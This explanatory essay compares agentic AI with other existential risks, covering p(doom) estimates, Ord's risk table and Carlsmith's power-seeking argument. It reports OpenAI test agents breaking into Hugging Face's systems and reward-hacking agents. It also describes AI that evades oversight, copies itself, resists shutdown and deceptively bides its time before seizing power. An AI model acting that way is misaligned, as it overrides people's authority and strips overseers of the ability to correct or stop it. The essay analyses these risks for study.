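# Agentic AI compared with other existential risks, and which of them one person can affect

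## Existential risk, catastrophe and agentic AI

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lists of such risks usually include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, environmental collapse, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Artificial intelligence is a newer entry, and people who estimate the probability of each risk often rate it the highest. They compare the risks mainly because money and careers spent on one can't go to the others.

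The comparison reached a wide public in 2023 with the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed it, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no numbers and uses the word "extinction" only for AI, so a person could sign it and still think that pandemics and nuclear war threaten something short of extinction, or that either is the bigger worry.

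### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, described extinction in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* as "the last human drawing the last breath".

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so the term includes some outcomes that people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives two examples that need not kill anyone: AI systems that permanently disempower humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Both count because the loss is permanent, which also means that humanity can't learn from the failure and try again.

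A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. Grey and Segerie use a wider definition that counts everyone affected, with a threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population, so mass unemployment or mass surveillance could qualify without mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only deaths in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its surveys ask about a five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start die, which today would mean more than 830 million deaths. This test is easier to apply across different threats. Almost nothing in history has come close to 10%. The 1918 influenza, one of Grey and Segerie's examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, or between 3% and 6% of a world population of about 1.8 billion.

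A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, with more than four billion deaths, five times the threshold for a global catastrophe. If the survivors rebuilt civilisation, it would still not be an existential catastrophe, and it would add nothing to an estimate of extinction risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes roughly this view in his 2023 essay *p(doom)*. He expects that a nuclear war would kill a very large number of people and set civilisation back immensely, but doubts that it would reach everywhere on earth. An AI takeover that kept everyone alive and comfortable but permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe with no deaths. A person can therefore consistently expect nuclear war to kill more people than AI and still consider AI the greater existential threat.

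That example depends on the survivors being able to recover. If they could never rebuild, the same war with the same death toll would be an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie treat such an unrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable, citing a single analysis from 2020. That seems weak support for a judgement that moves nuclear war so far down one list and not the other.

### AI that acts and AI that people use

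Agentic AI plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, with little human direction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes companies already using such agents to do market research, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. Someone who uses a chatbot as a tool reads its answer and decides what to do next, but an agent chooses its own steps towards the goal it was given, and may take some that nobody would have approved.

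In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a problem that OpenAI had set them in a test, though no person had decided that they should break in.

People worry about losing control of such systems, meaning that AI acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. The Hugging Face break-in meets only the first part of this definition, because OpenAI could still step in. It temporarily paused the training of a powerful model and promised closer monitoring. The Los Angeles Times uses the phrase more loosely when it describes a sharp rise in "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes full loss of control, in which a system evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. A system might become able to do this through recursive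 self-improvement, in which AI helps to build stronger AI faster than people can understand the result. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, as finding that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, so the fear is about future systems.

Several other harms from AI fall outside the phrase, and an estimate for agentic AI should not include them.

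Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. If a terrorist group gets help from a chatbot in designing a pathogen, the aim is the group's, and the AI may work exactly as its makers intended. Accidents in narrow systems are also a separate matter. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) contrasts talk of extinction with present-day harms, including a case in which a self-driving Waymo car struck a child in California. A car that reacts wrongly to a pedestrian does not plan to resist correction, and its maker can take it off the road.

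Gradual loss of human influence is harder to separate from agentic AI risk. People might hand over one decision after another because AI systems are cheaper or better, until they depend on the systems and cannot take the decisions back. Grey and Segerie call risks of this type systemic and stress that they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists the loss of human agency through delegation as a separate entry. If the loss of influence were permanent, it could well be an existential catastrophe. The figure for agentic AI excludes it because it involves no takeover, and because a better off-switch would do little against a dependence that people have chosen.

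Real cases will not always sort themselves so neatly. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested to Scripps News that a very capable system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Human hands do all the physical work there, yet the aim belongs to the AI, and so it counts as loss of control. Grey and Segerie concede that most real harms will mix causes, and they point to a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fit no single category. (Whether an ordinary war or pandemic that AI made more likely belongs on AI's account is a further problem, and a large one.)

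### What a p(doom) figure refers to

p(doom) is a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe, usually one that AI causes. The term began as something of an in-joke among programmers and AI researchers; Marcus recalls a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to say one's name and one's p(doom). It has since become a news item. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed in public and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that this was his personal view and not an estimate by Anthropic. A day later Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate",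 in an interview that NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. Newspapers then collected other people's figures and printed them together.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | about 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | NDTV Profit |
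| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | "catastrophic outcome" | not given | not given | Axios |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | not given | not given | not given | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Soares | over 95% | extinction | not given | his book: if labs build superhuman AI with present methods | Shendruk; International Business Times |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | not given | not given | not given | Axios |
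| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | not given | not given | Axios |

Gaps in the table make most of its figures hard to compare. Two figures are comparable only if they are for the same outcome and period and rest on the same assumption about whether anyone builds the advanced AI in question, and only Hubinger's and Hinton's come close to that.

Sources describe the outcome differently even when they quote the same number. Amodei's 10–25% is the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" in Axios, of "civilizational catastrophe" in International Business Times, and of human extinction in Shendruk's list, because she defines p(doom) that way. A survey figure could cause worse confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome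 between 2025 and 2030. NDTV reports this 10% shortly after Hinton's and rightly presents it as less alarming, although the percentages match. The experts judged each risk separately, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. Covid-19 killed about one in 1,000 by Marcus's count, so it would easily count as catastrophic in the survey, but it killed only a hundredth of the 10% of people required for a global catastrophe.

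The period an estimate covers can also change when it is reported. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times's own summary changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk's article changed it to "by 2030", perhaps because Coxon's remark about the end of the decade was circulating that week. That cuts ten years to about four. The period greatly affects what a figure means. A constant risk of 10% per decade adds up to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% risk by 2100 comes to only about 1.4% per decade. The danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant, so converting real estimates this way requires care.

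Then there is the condition. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) causes a catastrophe by some date is

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it).

Suppose two people both think that superintelligence, once it exists, has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If one is 90% sure that a lab will build it within ten years and the other puts that at 10%, their p(doom) figures for the decade are 18% and 2%, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is about what happens if superintelligence is built, whereas Hubinger's figure is an overall probability that also takes into account whether it is built. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey similarly put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe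 by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast.

### Probabilities without a record

All of these estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something. Someone who says 10% claims to be as confident in the event as in drawing a red ball from a bag of ten red balls and ninety white ones. For rain or plane crashes, a forecaster can start from an observed frequency. Human extinction and full-scale nuclear war have no such frequency because they have never happened. Epidemics and asteroid impacts have left some record, but it contains fewer events at the sizes that matter here. Nobody can check the estimates in the usual way, by seeing whether about one in ten of a forecaster's 10% predictions come true. Humanity's survival over the next ten years would also be weak evidence, favouring a person who said 1% over a person who said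 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and that averaging many experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in comments to Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Hinton partly agrees with them, saying in the same BBC interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". They are right about the evidence, and the difference between a p(doom) of 10% and one of 15% means little. It is less clear that people can do without such judgements. Marcus replies that a danger does not go away because people estimate it badly. Shendruk's own advice, to worry about the harms that AI does today, also seems to depend on the belief that extinction is unlikely enough to set aside, which is itself a subjective probability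 without a number.

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus consulted, suggested first asking what decision the number is for. If a government would act the same way at 10% as at 90%, and every plausible estimate lies in between, refining the estimate is a waste of effort. Marcus also quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who had arrived at 19% for a talk but warned that she might change it the next day. She then pointed out that more work on what goes on inside AI systems would itself lower the risk.

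Grace's last point is a reason to ask which of these threats is most likely to cause an existential catastrophe in a given period, and how much a particular person can reduce each one. The answers may point to different threats, because a person may do more good by spending an extra year working to reduce a smaller risk than a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

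## How separate risks add up to a total

Estimating AI's share of the total danger requires a probability for each threat and a rule for combining them. Adding the probabilities usually gives too high a total.

Two threats are independent if neither makes the other more or less likely. If two independent threats each have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, the chance that at least one does is 19%. In a hundred possible versions of the century, each threat causes a catastrophe in ten, and both do in one. Adding ten and ten counts that version twice, so the total is nineteen rather than twenty.

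For a longer list it is easier to work with the chances of survival. Humanity gets through the century only if it gets through every threat, so for independent threats with probabilities p₁ to pₙ the survival chances multiply:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Real threats are probably not independent. Governments that can't cooperate will be worse at controlling both weapons and AI, so catastrophes from the two would tend to occur together. This positive correlation lowers the total, which is the chance of at least one catastrophe. If two 10% threats always occurred together, the total would be only 10%. One threat can also make another less likely. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories, for example, might prevent an AI takeover. If two 10% threats could never occur together, the total would be the full 20%. However the threats are connected, the total is never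 smaller than the largest individual risk or larger than the sum of the risks.

These limits rule out some combinations of views. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates records a total existential risk of 1% for this century from the philosopher Will MacAskill, and a median of 19% for extinction by 2100 from a survey at a 2008 conference. MacAskill's total is incompatible with a 10% existential risk from AI over the same period.

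### Toby Ord's table

The best-known itemised estimate comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He gives his personal probability that each of several threats will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Aird's database holds most of the figures, and Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the estimates for unforeseen risks and environmental damage. The last two columns below are calculated from Ord's figures, and the final one assumes that the threats are independent.

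| Threat | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Share of the sum | Fall in the total if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 52.7% | 9.1 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% | 2.8 points |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% | 2.8 points |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 10.5% | 1.7 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.08 points |
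| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.08 points |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.08 points |

Ord's smaller entries hardly affect the total. He puts natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroid or comet impacts at 1 in a million. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explains these low numbers by applying the survival rule to the past. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about one in 500 million. Humans have no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons or AI.

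The seven rows add up to 19.0%. If the threats are independent, the total is 17.8%. Ord gives a total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The difference between the last two figures matters little, since 17.8% is about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, and a modest positive correlation between the threats would lower the total to Ord's figure.

AI makes up slightly more than half of the sum. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of 'The Precipice'*, overstates this share by taking Ord to assign about ten of his seventeen percentage points to AI, which would be 59%. That would leave seven points for everything else, but the other rows add up to nine. The mistake is an easy one to make, because it compares AI's full 10% with a total that already excludes the overlaps.

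### What remains when one risk is removed

Demographers face a version of this problem when they estimate how much longer people would live if nobody died of cancer. They can't just subtract the cancer deaths, because the people saved could still die of heart disease, accidents or something else. So they recalculate the chance of dying at each age with cancer removed and the other causes left in. Eliminating cancer would only postpone these people's deaths. Demographers call such causes competing risks, because death from one rules out death from the others.

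Existential catastrophes compete in much the same way. Removing AI from Ord's table lowers the independent total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a fall of 9.1 points, although AI's own risk is 10%. The other 0.9 of a point covers cases in which AI would have caused a catastrophe but another threat on the list would have done so too. The falls in the last column of the table add up to about a point less than the total, because removing one threat doesn't prevent a catastrophe that another would also have caused.

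Each entry can be read in two ways. The 10% risk from AI, for example, could be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nothing else did so first, or the chance that AI will be the threat that actually ends humanity's prospects. Only one threat can be the first to do that, so on the second reading the entries exclude each other and the total is their sum, 19%. Removing AI would still lower the total by less than ten points, because another threat would end humanity's prospects in some of the cases where AI would have. Ord's stated total fits the first reading slightly better, though his rounding is too coarse to settle which reading is right.

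The benefit of removing a risk also depends on what people have already done about the others. If humanity had eliminated every other risk in Ord's table, removing the risk from AI would lower the total by the full ten percentage points. Ord discusses these effects in an appendix on combining risks, and notes that they make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

When the risks are large, a small improvement in the odds of surviving one can matter more than a large improvement in the odds of surviving another. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and one that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance by five points, to 9%, is better than raising the second by forty points, to 80%, because the chance of surviving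 both is 9% × 40% = 3.6% in the first case and 4% × 80% = 3.2% in the second.

In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 participants in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks, with the aim of avoiding all three disasters. Participants gave more to the risks that money could reduce more, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

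At Ord's figures the error would be small. If the risks are treated as independent, taking one percentage point off the risk from AI lowers the total by 0.91 points, and taking one point off engineered pandemics lowers it by 0.85. The difference is much larger for someone who is nearly certain of an AI catastrophe. If they put that risk at 95%, eliminating a 1-in-30 pandemic risk would lower their total by less than 0.2 points, because AI would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

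In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) counts ignoring this background risk among the errors that make preventing any one catastrophe look more valuable than it is. This is awkward for people who argue from a high total, because the more dangerous they believe the century to be, the less value they can claim for averting a single threat while the rest remain.

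### Longer lists and longer chains

The way a person divides the danger into separate risks can change the probabilities they give, and therefore the total.

People tend to judge an event more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this unpacking. For example, people think somebody is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Perhaps people take the naming of a disease as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler let chance pick the item. Each participant estimated the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of the participant's phone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

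*Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, found a related bias, in which people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Errors like this can add up over a long list of unlikely catastrophes. If a person gives 1% to each of twenty independent threats whose real risk is 0.1%, the total comes to about 18% instead of 2%. The blog post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this kind of inflation and says it usually happens without numbers, when someone just says that there are many ways something could happen.

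The choice of rows in Ord's table could therefore affect AI's share. AI has one row, at 10%. If Ord had estimated the risks from takeover, misuse and a gradual loss of human influence separately, they might well have added up to more than that. But his row for other human-made risks combines permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, and it might also have grown if he had split it. Nobody has measured how large either effect would be.

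Shorter lists are not necessarily more accurate. When people give a higher figure for the detailed description, their two judgements are inconsistent, but the lower one may be the mistake, because they forgot some of the ways the event could happen. The blog post also includes the caveat that a long list inflates the total only if the separate entries are too high.

Splitting a single threat into the steps that lead to it tends to lower the estimate of its probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

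Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, uses Silver's forecast as a warning against the whole method and finds three faults in the usual chain of this kind:

- The person multiplies the chance of each step as it looks today. They should use its chance in a world where all the earlier steps have already happened, and a Trump who had won the early primaries was plainly a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed.
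- There may be other routes to the outcome that skip some of the steps.
- People shy away from probabilities near 100%, so each extra step drags the product down. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, and ten steps at 95% give about 60%.

Multiplication itself is not the problem. The probability that A, B and C all happen is always

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

"Fallacy" may therefore be too strong a word for a warning about the inputs, and the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* calls it only "purported". Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also asked for more examples before anyone called the method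 a reasoning trap. That is fair, but his estimate had around thirty steps, and it is hard to imagine anyone properly adjusting the thirtieth for the success of the first twenty-nine. Van Gelder (2016) notes in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that people are also said to make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. A plan that needs ten independent strokes of luck can then seem likely because each one does.

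Ord's figure for AI has only two steps. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance of somebody creating an AI more intelligent than humanity within the century, and then a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. That leaves less room for the fallacy than a longer argument such as Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI. Nuclear war involves more steps before it counts as an existential catastrophe, since Ord, like Marcus, doubts that it would reach everywhere. According to *Book Review: The Precipice*, he thinks Australia, New Zealand and tropical islands would have a good chance of keeping enough survivors to repopulate the earth. If people give too little probability to the later steps of a chain, Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war may be too low and the gap between it and AI too large, though how far this affected his estimate is guesswork.

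### What Ord's figures do not claim

Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He intends the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Aird found even that claim bold, and suspects that it may be appropriate to remain uncertain about the order of magnitude after years of research.

Errors of a factor of three are enough to change some comparisons. If AI's true risk is a third of Ord's figure and every other risk is three times his, AI makes up 11% of the sum and engineered pandemics are well ahead of it. If the errors go the other way, AI's share is 91%. The estimate of "about half" therefore depends heavily on Ord's central guesses. AI's lead over nuclear war is more robust. Even if AI's risk is a third of Ord's 10% and nuclear war's is three times his 0.1%, AI's is still eleven times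 as large.

Some critics give Ord's table even less weight. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, by a data scientist, also questions whether anyone can check such values, and accepts them only as a ranking of what Ord considers more and less likely (the writer would rank AI much lower). Ranks can't be added up, so on this view the total of 1 in 6 means very little and AI's share of it means nothing.

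Ord's figures also assume that humanity will respond to growing dangers with substantial efforts, and he said they would otherwise have been substantially higher. He compares the situation to Russian roulette, with humanity heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, and he expects it to take one out in time. A low estimate may therefore mean that a threat is mild or that Ord trusts people to deal with it, and the difference matters to anyone deciding where to work. The assumption also dates from March 2020, before any of today's AI agents existed.

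It is also unclear what the row for unaligned AI covers. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions a slow slide into a world run by AI, and deliberate misuse, but the table has no other row for AI. Aird's essay sets out the possible readings. If the 1 in 10 covers all of these dangers, agentic AI's share is smaller than 10%. If it covers only a takeover, the table may leave out much of AI's risk, or include some of it in the rows for other and unforeseen dangers.

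The unforeseen row is the oddest, because it gives a probability to things nobody has thought of. Ord's argument for including such a row is reasonable. People discovered many of the known threats only in the last hundred years, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no particular sign of the discoveries ending. But it is hard to think of evidence that would support 1 in 30 over 1 in 15 or 1 in 300, and Aird was surprised that the estimate was as high as the one for engineered pandemics and about 33 times as high as the one for nuclear war.

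AI's share of the sum depends heavily on the row for unforeseen risks, even though the risk from AI itself stays at 10%. Removing that row raises AI's share from 53% to 64%, and also removing the row for other human-made risks raises it to 73%. If the unforeseen risk is twice what Ord supposes, AI's share falls to 45%. A list that includes only the familiar threats will therefore give AI a larger share than Ord did, even if its author agrees with him about every threat on it.

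## How the estimate for agentic AI is built

Ord reached his 1 in 10 estimate for AI in two steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a similar argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see where Carlsmith thinks the danger lies and replace any number they disagree with. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, and critics still treat it as a leading statement of the case.

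The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. They are also strategically aware, meaning that the model is good enough to predict what would happen if they had more computing power or stopped people from turning them off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks this awareness because it models only the board.

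Carlsmith concentrates on systems that seek power because other malfunctions are easier to contain. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, an AI system trying to keep its power would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might plan better than they do.

### Six premises and their product

Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, and the deadline throughout is 2070. The last two columns follow from Carlsmith's figures.

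| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
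| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual premises.

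Raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises could increase the total most. Setting either to 100% would bring the total to 12.8%, and setting both to 100% would bring it to 32%. Raising the sixth would add almost nothing, but lowering it could reduce the total a lot, because the probabilities are multiplied and a low figure for any premise makes the result low. A reader who gave the sixth 10% would get a total of about 0.5%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises produce totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

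Multiplying six probabilities is open to the complaint people made about Silver's forecast for Trump, that each extra stage lowers the total. Carlsmith checked this by compressing the argument into three premises and got about 5% again, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six by then. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer thinks the framing itself lowers the estimate. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, but one could equally list what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found this far too confident. Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, since it can hide how many things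 need to be true at once. Neither side can settle this in general, so it seems better to look at the premises themselves.

### Whether anyone will build such systems

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. His 65% for the first premise drew on forecasts that quickly became outdated, including a 2017 survey in which the typical expert gave machines a 30% or 50% chance, depending on the wording, of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. Thorstad (2026), while making a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that some critics doubt anyone can build machines powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. That doubt is harder to sustain now. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agents can complete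 some tasks that would take people weeks. This does not meet Carlsmith's standard, because a system could finish long tasks without outperforming the best people at anything that brings power, but 2070 is still more than forty years away.

The second premise could fail if planning turned out to be unnecessary. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need it, and a collection of narrow programs might do most valuable work more safely. Carlsmith replies that many tasks benefit from planning, and that it may also appear as a by-product of training. He uses "incentives" broadly, so that if people want tables and can only make flammable ones, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Companies now sell agents because customers want work done without supervising each step. This supports his argument, but it doesn't show that every profitable agent will need strategic awareness.

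Treating both premises as certain would raise Carlsmith's original total to 9.9%, close to his revised figure, even if his other probabilities stayed the same. But those might change too. He gave the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to learn how to build safe systems. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, developers will have had less time to learn this.

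### Whether the systems would seek power

Carlsmith finds the third premise hard to judge because it compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that won't do so in the circumstances it will actually meet, and the developer can also limit the system's abilities and monitor it closely. The premise is true only if building such a system is much harder than building a dangerous one that looks good enough to release.

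The main reason for concern is the way developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well on some measure, without directly choosing or fully understanding the goals the system acquires. Thorstad describes two ways this goes wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could see none. Second, a system may learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it reached a place with plenty of keys.

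Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This test shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent will behave when it works towards a target for several days. In 2026, some agents behaved a good deal worse than a chatbot's answers would suggest.

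His point about the degree of misalignment is stronger. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, because its goals would differ from what people want, but it would be almost harmless. The known examples of training gone wrong don't come close to a system that would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve its goals.

The fourth premise usually rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent wants, it is likely to do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off, so agents with very different goals might all seek these things. Thorstad distinguishes three claims here:

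- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The case for existential risk depends on the last of these, and he argues that its defenders mostly establish the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

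The mathematician's version of the argument comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. They define the power of a situation s as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in s, R(s) is the reward for being in s right now, and E is the average over possible sets of rewards. The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for an agent that weights later rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. Suppose such an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several positions to move between, or shut down for good. If the rewards are shuffled among all the positions, counting shutdown as one of them, then shutting down is best roughly only when the highest reward lands on shutdown. Under most shufflings,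 the agent therefore does better by entering a room. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they will gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking over, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also do better by staying on. Second, if the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states, where the agent could only count sheep and which it could never leave, the theorem's reasoning would favour going there. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to distrust counting options. Third, training doesn't assign values at random, and neither does upbringing. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one.

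These objections seem right about the theorem, but they weaken Carlsmith's estimate less. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, not that a wide range of agents want control of the world. It also already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build. Thorstad restates the premises without that conditional structure. An argument can also fail to show that something is likely and still leave it with a probability of 20%. Thorstad does give a reason to choose lower numbers for the third and fourth premises. Halving both would cut the original total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

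### From costly damage to permanent loss of power

A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and far below one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States, $16 trillion. People would have many chances to react after damage on that scale and before humanity was permanently disempowered. They could recall products, pass laws and agree on international bans. Carlsmith points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have so far chosen not to clone humans. AI systems without dangerous goals could also help deal with those that have them.

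Carlsmith still gives the fifth premise 40%, mostly because of time pressure and competition. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have little time between the first serious failure and one they can't reverse. Safety methods may also make systems more expensive or less capable, so that cautious companies fall behind reckless ones. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because seizing power too early would risk discovery. People would then have no series of increasingly serious accidents to learn from. This would require successful deception, which he regards as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will be watching for.

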